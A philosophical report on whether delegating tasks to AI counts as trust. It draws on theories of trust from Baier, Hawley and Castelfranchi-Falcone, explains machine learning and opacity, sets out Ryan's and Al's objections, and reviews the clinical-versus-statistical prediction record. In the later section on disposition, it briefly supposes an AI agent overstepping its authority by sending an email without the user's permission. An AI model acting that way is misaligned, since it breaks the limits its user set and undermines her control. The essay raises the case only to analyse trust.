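# Is delegating a task to AI an act of trust? Machine competence and human understanding

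## What trust, reliance and delegation mean

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) programs to draft contracts, write software and sort medical images, and they can seldom say in full what the task requires or follow how the program arrived at its result. Philosophers of trust and technology disagree about whether delegating a task in this way amounts to trusting the program. Some hold that it does, while others reply that people can rely on machines but not trust them. The two sides often mean different things by "trust", and most of their definitions come from work on dealings between people.

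### Reliance

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who intends it to cover people, artefacts and natural processes. A traveller relies on the ticket seller to process a ticket before the train leaves. Someone heating a meal relies on the microwave door to open after two minutes, and a sailor relies on the tide to peak at 8:30.

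A person can rely on an event without believing that it will happen. According to Richard Holton's 1994 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, she only needs to plan around the supposition that it will. A hiker who doubts that an old footbridge will bear her weight still relies on it once she steps onto it. A person can also rely on someone who doesn't know it, such as a ticket seller who is unaware that anyone is counting on him.

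Ordinary English does not clearly distinguish "trust" from "rely on". People say that they trust their bathroom scale and rely on their cardiologist. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that this makes it hard to test intuitions about trust and AI by asking what sounds right. The philosophical distinction therefore needs a firmer basis than usage.

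### Baier's argument that trust is more than reliance

The modern debate goes back largely to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the moral philosopher Annette Baier, who looked for cases in which people rely on others without trusting them. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, and they may have decent grounds for doing so, since new security guards will frighten off poisoners and the shopkeeper wants to protect his profits. They no longer trust the other shoppers to leave the food alone, but they still rely on them to do so because they count on their fear of the guards. Baier adds that a comedian relies on an audience's reactions, and a blackmailer on a victim's, without trusting them.

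Her best-known example concerns the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that his neighbours set their clocks by it. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but they could not have complained that he had let them down, let alone betrayed them. They relied on his routine as they would have relied on a clock, regardless of his attitude towards them.

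Baier concluded that a person who trusts relies on another's good will towards her. She accepts that the other could harm her, out of ill will or indifference, but does not expect it to happen. This explains why failed trust feels different from a failed forecast. Baier wrote that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down", and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* rightly objects that most later writers have dropped the second half of the phrase. A neighbour who forgets to water the plants has let their owner down but hardly betrayed her, so a theory that ties trust to betrayal alone will miss much of the trust in ordinary life.

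### Four accounts of the extra element

Most philosophers since Baier have agreed that trust is more than reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also broadly agree that the truster must be open to harm and must count on the other party to be able and willing to do what is wanted. They disagree about whether that willingness has to come from a particular source.

Baier's answer, good will, faces two objections. Good will seems unnecessary, because people trust strangers for directions without supposing that the strangers feel much for them. Holton's example of a confidence trickster suggests that it is also insufficient. A man poses as a stranded traveller and asks passers-by for the price of a ticket. His scheme works only if they are kind, so he relies on their good will, and he is exposed to its limits, because they may walk on. This meets nearly all of Baier's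 conditions, yet nobody would say that he trusts the people he is cheating. The philosopher Zac Cogley proposed that the truster must also believe that the other person owes her good will, which the trickster does not believe of his victims. Karen Jones, who had defended a version of Baier's view, suggested broadening "good will" to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. She later gave up that approach, arguing that such a broad term would mean only that some positive motive is present.

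Russell Hardin explained trust through self-interest instead. His *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, describes trust as "encapsulated interest". On this account, I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you your own reasons to take my interests into account. This suits dealings between a customer and a supplier who hardly know each other, but it makes trustworthiness hard to distinguish from reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them nearby as material for his sexual fantasies. He values the relationship and looks after most of their interests to preserve it. If the women knew his motive, they could still safely predict that he would go on treating them well, but they would not call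 him trustworthy.

Holton located the difference between trust and reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. We can regard another person as a mechanism whose movements we predict, or we can take what Holton called the participant stance and treat them as responsible for what they do. On his account, to trust someone is to rely on them from that stance, and so to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Kant's neighbours did not take this stance towards his walks. Critics have replied that some failures are accidental and should not prompt a feeling of betrayal, and that many dealings between responsible people do not involve trust. Cogley adds that the stance does not rule out the trickster either. His example is the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff, who did not trust his victims to do as he wanted. Cogley argues that the participant stance fails to support that conclusion.

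Katherine Hawley's 2014 account of trust does not require particular motives or feelings. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment, whatever their reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because she is a bad judge of quantities. Someone who lives off her leftovers relies on her, but he has no grievance on the day she brings the right amount, because she has promised nothing. If the two regularly eat together, and she tells him what she plans to bring and he says how much he looks forward to it, something like a commitment has formed, and he may reasonably expect an apology if there are no leftovers.

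Hawley's account also explains distrust, which is more than a lack of reliance. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, as the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* observes, but it would be odd to say that anyone distrusts the table. For Hawley, distrust requires believing that the other party has a commitment and refusing to rely on it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate.

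The account also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save the officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. If the veteran is describing trust correctly, we can trust people to do something they have not committed to doing. A defender of Hawley might answer that the rescuers had a deeper commitment to save whoever was in most danger, but this stretches the meaning of "commitment" as much as Jones stretched "good will".

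None of the four has won general acceptance. Joshua Kelsall rejects even the common starting point, that trust is a form of reliance, and argues that this view cannot explain how people come to trust again after a betrayal. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. In predictive trust, a person relies on another to do something and believes that the other will do it. In affective trust, the person also thinks that the other *ought* to do it. Ferrario uses "trust" to mean reliance that involves little checking.

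This report uses "trust in the full sense" for the richer notion that Baier, Hardin, Holton and Hawley were all trying to capture. It means reliance plus a further expectation of the trusted party, such as good will, a commitment, or a responsibility to come through. Neither Faulkner's predictive trust nor the neighbours' confidence in Kant meets this definition.

### Delegation, competence and disposition

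A person delegates when she gives a task to another person or a machine, called the delegate, and makes her own plans depend on the result. Delegation is narrower than reliance. A sailor relies on the tide, for example, but does not give it a task.

Definitions of delegation in writing on AI differ in how much they require. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds further requirements, including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear boundaries, and "mechanisms for establishing trust" between the parties. These may be sound advice for people who design such systems, but they make the definition less useful here. Because it includes trust, using it would partly settle whether delegating to a machine is an act of trust before any case had been examined.

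A delegate can fail in two ways. It may lack competence, the ability to do the task well. Or it may have the ability but not use it as the delegator asked, within the limits she set, which is a failure of disposition. Zanotti and colleagues point out that we may be sure someone wishes us well and still not trust him with a job he cannot do. The babysitter in Baier's example shows a failure of disposition when he decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He means well and may paint beautifully, but he has taken charge of something the parents never entrusted to him.

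The babysitter example also shows that disposition is broader than good will. It covers a delegate's tendency to understand a task's limits correctly and stay within them, whatever causes that tendency. We can therefore ask about a machine's disposition without first deciding whether the machine has motives.

Disposition matters because instructions are never complete. Baier discusses a child whose parent sends him to post an important letter at the corner mailbox. Even this simple errand can require judgement. She recalls that in Washington on Inauguration Day the authorities sealed the mailboxes as a security precaution. Without having told him so, the parent counts on the child to bring the letter home in such a case, and not to leave it on the ledge or wander across the city in search of another box. Baier argues that the more room a delegate has for judgement, the harder it is to tell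 whether he has failed, and the easier it is for him to hide a failure. Patients and householders let surgeons and plumbers decide what needs doing, so a careless or dishonest surgeon or plumber can pass off a bad result as an honest decision that went wrong.

The same gap exists when people delegate to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps from a request in everyday language. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that the vagueness of these requests gives agents more discretion over how to proceed. The paper therefore examines whether agents use their authority as users expect, which is mostly a matter of disposition.

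### How programmers fit a machine learner, and what opacity is

In a conventional program, someone has written the rule for every step. Tax software multiplies the income in each band by that band's rate because a programmer told it to. This method works as long as people can state the rule. Nearly every literate adult can tell a handwritten 7 from a handwritten 1, but nobody can write down a rule for telling them apart from the brightness of each pixel.

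A machine learner is a program whose behaviour comes from examples or feedback. To build one that reads digits, programmers collect many thousands of images and attach the correct digit to each. They choose a formula that takes in the brightness of every dot and puts out a score for each of the ten digits. The formula contains a large quantity of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which usually start at random values, so that the first answers are no better than guesses. The programmers also choose a *loss*, a measure of how wrong an answer is. If *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th image, *y*ᵢ its correct digit, *f* the formula with parameters *θ*, and ℓ the penalty for a single answer, then the average loss over *n* examples is

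L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

A computer then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers it. This changes θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) gives the slopes of the loss and η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the formula gets most of the examples right. In a related method, learning from feedback, the program produces a move in a game or an answer to a question, a person or procedure scores it, and the adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models commonly use both methods, first fitting the program to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and then adjusting it with feedback on its answers.

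Success on the original examples proves little, since a formula with enough parameters could store them. Programmers therefore test it on images that were not used to fit it. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025), much AI research aims at methods that generalise reliably to new data. A program that does so has a *grasp* of the task in the limited sense that it has picked up the features on which success depends and still performs well in new cases. It may or may not have any conscious understanding. A good test score does not guarantee a grasp. If every 7 in the collection came from one writer with a thick pen, the program may be relying on the thickness of the line, and test images from the same collection would not expose the mistake. Paaßen and colleagues add that people use language models far beyond the purposes for which developers trained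 them, so a test on data of the original kind may be a poor guide to performance in those uses.

The programmers choose the examples, the formula and the loss, and write the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but they do not write the rule that the finished program applies. That rule is spread across the parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. This makes the program opaque, meaning that a user cannot follow or survey the steps that led to a result.

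A program can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. An engineer with full access to its parameters can print every one of them, check any single multiplication by hand, and still be unable to say why the program took a smudged mark for a 7. Opacity also depends on the person. Tax software is opaque to most taxpayers, but the programmer who wrote it can trace any figure back to a line of instructions. The makers of a large machine learner, however, are mostly in the same position as its users. Researchers have methods that can explain only some of what the parameters do. An opaque program may be very accurate or quite unreliable. The user cannot tell its competence or disposition from the steps it computes, so she has to judge both mainly by what it does.

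## The argument that using a machine learner is trust, and the main objection

Someone who acts on a machine learner's answers without being able to follow its steps seems to be in much the same position as a patient with a surgeon. One argument for calling this trust has four steps:

1. People use machine learners for tasks whose requirements they cannot write out.
2. They therefore cannot confirm in advance that what a program has learned covers everything the task needs.
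3. To act on the program's output is then to depend, under uncertainty, on its having grasped the task.
4. To depend in this way on another's competence is to trust.

If all four are true, using a machine learner is an act of trust. Critics mostly attack step 4, arguing that depending on competence is only reliance. The earlier steps also need some qualification, which limits how many uses of AI the argument could cover even if the critics were wrong.

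### Tasks that nobody can write out

The first step goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for instance, but cannot list the features they recognise it by. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why programmers had struggled to automate many tasks that people find easy. Reading handwriting is one such task, so programmers fit programs to examples of handwriting.

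David Weinberger, a writer on technology and a former philosophy professor, thinks that machine learners go well beyond human tacit skill. In a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he describes a medical program fitted to millions of health records. Its developers do not tell it that smoking is linked to lung disease. It might find that a certain pattern of veins in the retina is an early sign of arthritis, but only when fifty other factors have particular values, and those fifty might change depending on how they interact. No doctor ever knew this, even tacitly. For Weinberger, such programs work because they represent the world better than our rules do, using more detail without having to simplify it until a person can follow. He also remarks that people who complain that nobody knows how machine learning works are admitting that it does work.

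Polanyi's cases differ from Weinberger's in how easily a user can check the result. A literate adult who can't state the rule for recognizing a handwritten 7 can still see at once that a program has misread one. Nobody can look at a retina and see that a forecast of arthritis is wrong. Doctors have to wait to see whether the patient develops the disease, and even then a single case proves little, because the forecast is a probability. If the program gives each of a thousand patients an 80 per cent chance of developing the disease, about eight hundred should develop it. Doctors can find out whether the program's probabilities are sound by comparing many forecasts with outcomes, but the comparison doesn't explain why they are sound.

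Weinberger infers from a program's success that it has found something true about the world, though he makes the claim more cautiously in *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023). He writes that sometimes the model is complex because the world is, but sometimes an intelligible explanation exists and nobody has found it yet. The program may also have picked up the wrong pattern, a risk that Zanotti and colleagues illustrate with programs that look for cancer in images of skin. In tests, these programs have matched and often outperformed human specialists, yet some do significantly worse on dark skin. A program can score well despite a serious weakness when the images used for fitting and testing include few patients from some group.

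If "confirm" in step 2 means prove beyond doubt, the step is true but uninteresting, since no employer can prove in advance that a new employee will cope with everything either. If the step means that users have no good evidence beforehand, it is false, because developers test programs on new cases and can look for particular faults. Weinberger himself mentions that people can find some kinds of bias without knowing the cause, by comparing cases that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's sex. A more defensible version is that tests give good evidence about cases like those tested, but without a full list of what the task requires, nobody can be sure the tests include every kind of case that matters. The weakness on dark skin was easy to describe and measure once someone had thought to look for it.

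Step 3 holds for some uses and not others. A writer who asks a program for a word she has forgotten, and recognises it when she sees it, does not depend on the program's grasp of anything. A doctor who acts on a forecast she cannot check does, because her success depends on whether the program has picked up the features that matter. But she may not think of it that way. She may only have noticed that the program is usually right, much as people take a medicine without any view about how it works. Trust is usually understood as an attitude, and step 3 establishes little about the doctor's attitude.

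### The beliefs behind a decision to delegate

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, researchers at Italy's National Research Council, have analyzed in detail the mental state of a person who delegates. Their paper *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000) calls trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". The person who trusts must have goals and beliefs, because trusting means counting on another party to bring about something one wants. The trusted party need not be a thinking agent, although the paper discusses only those that are.

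Suppose a business owner sends a contract to a translator. On this model, she believes that he can translate it, which is a belief about competence, and that he will, which is a belief about disposition. She also believes that she needs his help, or is at least better off with it, and she expects to end up with a usable translation. Because the translator is a person, her view of his disposition also includes the beliefs that he intends to do the work, won't change his mind halfway through, and considers himself capable of it. Her trust concerns one task and one goal, so she can trust him with the contract without trusting him with her accounts.

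How much she trusts him depends on how firmly she holds these beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone express this as a product:

degree of trust = C(opportunity) × C(ability) × C(will do)

Here C stands for the credibility, between 0 and 1, that she gives to each belief. "Opportunity" means that circumstances allow the translator to do the job. When the delegate is a person, the last term is itself a product:

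C(will do) = C(intends) × C(persists)

Suppose she puts opportunity and intention at 0.95 each, and ability and persistence at 0.9 each. Her degree of trust is then about 0.73, well below any of the individual beliefs, because a failure at any one point would ruin the outcome. The formula treats the beliefs as independent, which is often unrealistic. For example, a translator who finds the text too hard is also more likely to give up.

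Trust in this sense comes in degrees, but the owner must either send the contract or keep it. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore add a threshold, which varies with a person's willingness to accept risk. Two owners could both have a degree of trust of 0.73 and make opposite decisions. The model also includes a limit on acceptable damage. If one mistranslated clause could bankrupt the business, the owner may refuse to delegate, however unlikely the mistake and however cheap the service. An ordinary calculation of expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, has no such limit, so the benefits can outweigh any finite loss that is improbable enough.

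The owner must also decide how much to find out about the translator before hiring him. At some point, one more reference is worth less than the effort of getting it. If she checks too little, she may hire someone incompetent, fail to supervise him, or leave him decisions he can't handle. If she is too suspicious, she loses good opportunities and wastes time on supervision, and she may write instructions so detailed that the translator can't use his own skill. With a machine learner, she can only go so far in writing detailed instructions, since she is using the program partly because she can't write them.

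Castelfranchi and Falcone developed the model partly in answer to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that people in business who talk of trust are only calculating risks, so the word adds nothing. They agree that if trust were just a subjective probability, economists should drop the term. But a probability leaves out the reasons behind it. One manager may have complete faith in a colleague but think the task nearly impossible, while another thinks the task easy but doubts the colleague. Both may put the chance of success at 50 per cent, yet one may delegate and the other refuse. To improve the odds, the first would try to change the circumstances, while the second would work on the colleague's skills or motivation.

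Their other example is a father who worries about the young man accompanying his daughter. He asks his son what the young man is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent, rather than how likely he is to assault her. He also knows that the colour of the young man's car is irrelevant. A theory that contained only the probability of an assault could not explain why facts about the young man's character and upbringing should change that probability but the colour of his car should not.

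The model also extends to tools. Castelfranchi and Falcone's *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998), a paper on systems of interacting agents, treats reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust, then works up to social trust, which involves morality and reputation. Their chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy* (2020) still maintains that people can trust instruments and technologies. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) adopts their theory for a pilot study of language models.

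If we accept this vocabulary, step 4 is true almost by definition. If the owner uses a translation program instead of a translator, she still has beliefs about competence, disposition, her own need and the likely result. She lacks only the beliefs about intention, persistence and self-confidence. But much of the answer to Williamson depends on those. In their 2000 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote that risk is about an outcome but trust is about somebody, and that a person who trusts needs a theory of the other's mind. The part of the answer that still applies to a translation program is that a bad result can come from the program or from circumstances, such as a blurred scan of the contract, and that the remedies differ. The same is true of a car, which can skid because of worn tyres or because of ice. The model shows that the beliefs behind reliance have a structure, but it gives no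 reason to think that holding such beliefs about a tool is more than reliance.

### The objection that competence is not enough

The dispute became practically important in 2019, when an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the organisations that build and use it. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

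Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts theories of trust into three families. Rational accounts treat trust as a prediction about what someone will do, affective accounts add good will, and normative accounts add an expectation about what the person *ought* to do. All three require the truster to have some confidence in the other party, think it competent, and be open to harm if it fails. Ryan grants that people's dealings with AI can meet these conditions. But affective and normative accounts also require that the trusted party have a suitable motive and be capable of betrayal, and he thinks AI can't have such a motive or betray anyone.

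On the affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, the trusted person cares about the truster's interests and responds to the thought that she is counting on him. A friend should keep a secret because he cares about her, not just because he would get into trouble if he told. Ryan argues that an AI system feels nothing, so its decisions do not matter to it, even though programmers may give it something that works like a motive or make it imitate emotional reactions.

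On the normative account, a trusted party must understand what the other person expects and be able to judge whether there is good reason to disappoint them. Ryan imagines a man who asks a friend to keep a secret, which turns out to be that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. The friend may rightly go to the police, and he can answer for his choice, which no AI system can do. Some philosophers think that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that the companies that make and use AI are responsible for it, as other manufacturers are for their products. He fears that calling the machine trustworthy would make it easier for these companies to shift the blame.

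AI meets the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan says that this account describes reliance and should not count as a theory of trust. He borrows two arguments from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. First, competent people with the same evidence should agree on whether someone is reliable, but we don't expect them to agree on whether to trust him. Second, former enemies who sign a peace treaty place some trust in each other despite a terrible record. Like Baier, Ryan adds that failed reliance brings disappointment, not betrayal, as when a computer won't start or an office lift is out of order.

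Ryan applies the same test to a story by Herman Tavani, another philosopher, about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light, but it refuses. He feels let down but concedes that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no choice. Ryan sees this as misplaced trust.

Ryan's treatment of the rational account is the weakest part of his argument. A peace treaty shows that trust can go beyond the evidence, but it doesn't follow that trust always does. Rejecting the rational account because it ignores motives assumes that trust requires a motive, which defenders of that account deny. Tavani's reaction is also awkward for Ryan. Baier allowed that failed trust can leave people merely let down, and Tavani did feel let down. Calling his feeling a mistake would require an independent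 reason to think that machines are the wrong object for it.

### The argument from the function of trust

Pepijn Al offers such a reason in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Following Jones, Al starts from what trust does for people. Much of what we want requires other people's help, which makes us vulnerable to them. But people, unlike the weather, can respond when they learn that someone is counting on them. If I trust a friend with a secret, my trust gives him an additional reason to keep it, which lowers my risk.

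Al argues that people merely rely on AI, because it does not respond to trust or blame. A driver's confidence in her car does not keep it from breaking down. Likewise, YouTube does not recommend better videos to viewers who trust it, and blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not improve the next route. He says people should instead direct their trust, and their blame when things go wrong, at the developers and the institutions that use AI, who can respond to both.

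Ryan reaches a similar conclusion about organisations. He says eBay customers trust the company to deal with fraud but only rely on its website and algorithms. He and Al disagree about pets. In Ryan's example, the owner of a dog that tears up the couch had only relied on it to behave. Al argues that people can trust a dog if it responds to their trust. He applies the same condition to hospitals, so a hospital whose staff are indifferent to patients' trust is not trustworthy even if its care is perfect. Ryan requires the trusted party to have feelings or moral responsibility, whereas Al requires only responsiveness, which is easier to test for.

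One difficulty for Al is that people often trust without telling anyone. The reader of a field guide to mushrooms may stake her life on an author who will never hear of her, so her trust cannot give him an extra reason to be careful. Al could answer that authors of such guides know readers will depend on them. That seems right, but it means that a general awareness of being relied on is enough to provide the extra reason.

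Al compares current AI systems with cars. The comparison suits a route planner well, but chatbots are a harder case because a user can type that she is counting on the answer for a court filing, and what she types affects the output. Experiments could test whether such a sentence makes the answer more accurate. If it did, Al would have to decide whether the change in behaviour is enough for trust, as it appears to be with the dog, or whether the program must also take her dependence as a reason. If he insists on the second, he would need something like Ryan's claim about what machines lack on the inside.

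### Defences of trustworthy AI

The objection, as Zanotti and colleagues set it out, is that something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, good will or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have none of these, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they are not untrustworthy either, as a swindler is, because neither term applies to them.

Zanotti and colleagues accept that present AI systems lack motives and obligations, but they argue that the debate about the first premise has reached a stalemate. Philosophers disagree about both what "trust" means and which relationships are examples of it, so they have no neutral list of examples against which to test a definition. Zanotti and colleagues suggest asking instead what purpose the term was meant to serve in the European guidelines.

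The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what a system does and, as far as possible, why. From these the expert group derived seven requirements. People must be able to oversee a system and make their own decisions when they use it, and the system must be safe and technically robust. It must also protect personal data, be open about how it works, treat different groups of people fairly, and take account of its effects on society and the environment. The seventh requirement is that someone must be accountable for what the system does.

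Accuracy is part of technical robustness, which is only one of the seven requirements. Ryan recommends that the field use the term "reliable AI" instead, but Zanotti and colleagues reply that this would leave out most of what the group asked for. A program for detecting skin cancer can be highly accurate on average and still be unfair to some patients.

They propose separate notions of trust between people and trust in AI. In both cases, the truster is vulnerable and the other party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Their example is a colleague, Jessie, who holds a rickety ladder while someone climbs it. Jessie might get distracted, but she has a moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose, which gives the climber some assurance. For an AI system, the assurance comes from fairness, transparency and human oversight.

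This is a reasonable answer to the policy question, since regulators need a word for more than accuracy, but it is less convincing as an account of trust. Jessie has an obligation to the climber, whereas a program's fairness is a property that its designers gave it. Ryan could demand all seven of the group's requirements and still insist that the designers are the ones to trust. Zanotti and colleagues concede that one could choose a different word for AI, or treat "trustworthy" as a metaphor. Their proposal also doesn't support step 4, because they think that trust has to involve more than confidence in performance. On their account, a user who relies only on a program's competence does not trust it.

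Other writers relax one of the conditions for trust so that the concept covers AI. Ferrario, for example, counts reliance as trust when it involves little checking. Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "virtual trust" in robots that appear to people as social partners, and Georg Starke and colleagues loosen the concept of intention enough that some artificial systems might have intentions. Critics can agree that each account describes something real but deny that it is trust.

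*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) therefore asks which concept of trust would serve people best. It identifies a drawback of the narrow view that earlier contributors to the debate had overlooked. If people can trust only agents, they can distrust only agents. A patient might refuse a diagnosis from a program because it has often failed people like her. On the narrow view, she misuses the word when she says she distrusts the program. Ryan could reply that she considers the program unreliable and distrusts the hospital that bought it. But she may have nothing against the hospital, and "unreliable" is a weak word for a program that keeps failing the same group of patients.

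### Which disagreements are about words

If the business owner uses a translation program for her contract, Ryan, Al, Castelfranchi and Falcone could all agree that the program has no good will towards her, that she has decent evidence that it is accurate, and that a bad mistake would cost her money. They would still disagree about whether she trusts it. That disagreement is about the word "trust", because nothing about the program or the owner's situation would settle it.

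Psychological research on "trust in AI" cannot settle the question either. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), empirical studies tend to measure cognitive trust by whether users accept and act on a system's information or advice, or by whether they find the system competent and useful. A high score on such a measure shows that people rely on the system and believe it is competent, and Ryan never denied that they do either.

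Ryan also thinks that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see machines as human and helps companies escape responsibility. These are predictions about behaviour that researchers could test by describing the same system to different people in different terms, but Ryan supports them only with argument. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports some related evidence that people tend to place more cognitive trust in AI systems that behave more sociably. A sociable manner is no guide to accuracy, so it could easily lead people to rely on a system more than its record warrants.

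Evidence also bears on the first three steps of the argument, but it has to be gathered separately for each task. Programmers can try to write the rules for a task and see how far they get. Developers can test a program on kinds of cases missing from its examples and investigate whether its successes come from the features that matter. Researchers can observe how often users check the output before acting on it. Step 3 doesn't apply to a user who checks everything, even if she says she trusts the program.

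Step 4, by contrast, fails as it stands on the definition of trust in the full sense, because depending on competence does not include any further expectation of the other party. A defender has to show that users expect something more from the machine, and that it is the right sort of thing. Disposition is the obvious candidate. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, draws on a model that divides trust into perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. It notes that an agent may produce good output without respecting the limits of its authority. An agent could, for instance, write an excellent email and send it without permission. Most earlier research looked at systems that only recommend or inform, where this problem hardly comes up.

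Someone who gives an AI agent access to her inbox counts on it to write well and to send nothing she hasn't approved. But she may count on it to wait for her approval only in the way she counts on her car's brakes, because they have worked so far and an engineer has tested them. In that case, she relies on the agent without trusting it in the full sense.

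## Statistical formulas against expert judgement, and whose advice people take

A driver's confidence in her brakes comes mostly from their record. Since the 1920s, psychologists and sociologists have compared experts' records with those of statistical formulas in predicting outcomes for parolees, patients and students. Such a formula may only add up a few numbers. Anyone can follow it, and nobody supposes it has a mind. The remaining question is whether a better record is reason enough to give a formula a decision that an expert used to make.

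### The record since 1928

The earliest known comparison concerned 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each, such as the crime, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts regarded as favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, though the count covered every offender.

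In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the roughly twenty studies that had compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in her head or discusses them with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same prediction. Meehl found that the mechanical method did at least as well in every study but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie.

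The experts often had more information than the formulas. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted the grades of new college students after interviewing them and reading their test scores, personality results and an eight-page form about their hobbies and homes. The equation used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

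In another early study, hospital staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, while a researcher scored the same patients on a 30-item scale. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the 56 patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of the 139 who did not improve, compared with 52 per cent and 49 per cent for the psychiatrists. Many of the facts used in the scale were psychiatric impressions, so the staff were evidently noticing useful things about their patients but combining them badly.

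William Grove and his colleagues later gathered every study they could find in English that compared the two methods on health or human behaviour. The 136 studies covered medical diagnosis, success in jobs, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. In each, the experts had at least the same information as the formula. Because a study could contain many comparisons, the researchers took the median difference in accuracy as its result. They counted a win only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct, and called anything smaller a tie.

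On this count, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 64. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, appeared in 2000. It found that mechanical prediction had an average advantage of about 10 per cent and was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis. Professional training and experience did little to close the gap. The eight studies in which experts did better had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the additional information the experts had.

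Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should count in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less to run. Lower cost may be a good reason for a hospital to adopt a formula, but it isn't evidence of greater accuracy, and nearly half the studies were ties. The comparisons also cover only tasks for which someone had already chosen what to predict, decided which facts to record and found out how each case ended. They provide little evidence about who should do that earlier work.

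### Why simple formulas do well

Most of these formulas are linear, which means that each fact gets a number, each number gets a weight, and the prediction depends on the sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here *x*₁ might be a student's test result and *w*₁ the importance given to it. A statistician normally chooses the weights that best fit a sample of past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes called the resulting formula a proper linear model. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he asked how much accuracy is lost when the weights are chosen in some other way.

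Dawes found that surprisingly little is lost. One of his examples was predicting the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each. The average human judge's forecasts had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. A formula that weighted all ten facts equally reached 0.60. Dawes also had a computer choose the weights at random, provided that each fact counted in the right direction. Those formulas averaged 0.51.

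Random weights can work because useful predictors tend to be correlated. A student with high test scores usually has good earlier grades too, so she ranks near the top whichever counts for more. The choice of predictors, and of whether each one raises or lowers the forecast, matters more than the exact weights, and people made both choices. Dawes first put all the predictors on a common scale, which may be why his equal weights did so well. Grove and Meehl found that adding up raw scores worked less well than fitted weights, and in a raw total, the predictor with the largest numbers dominates.

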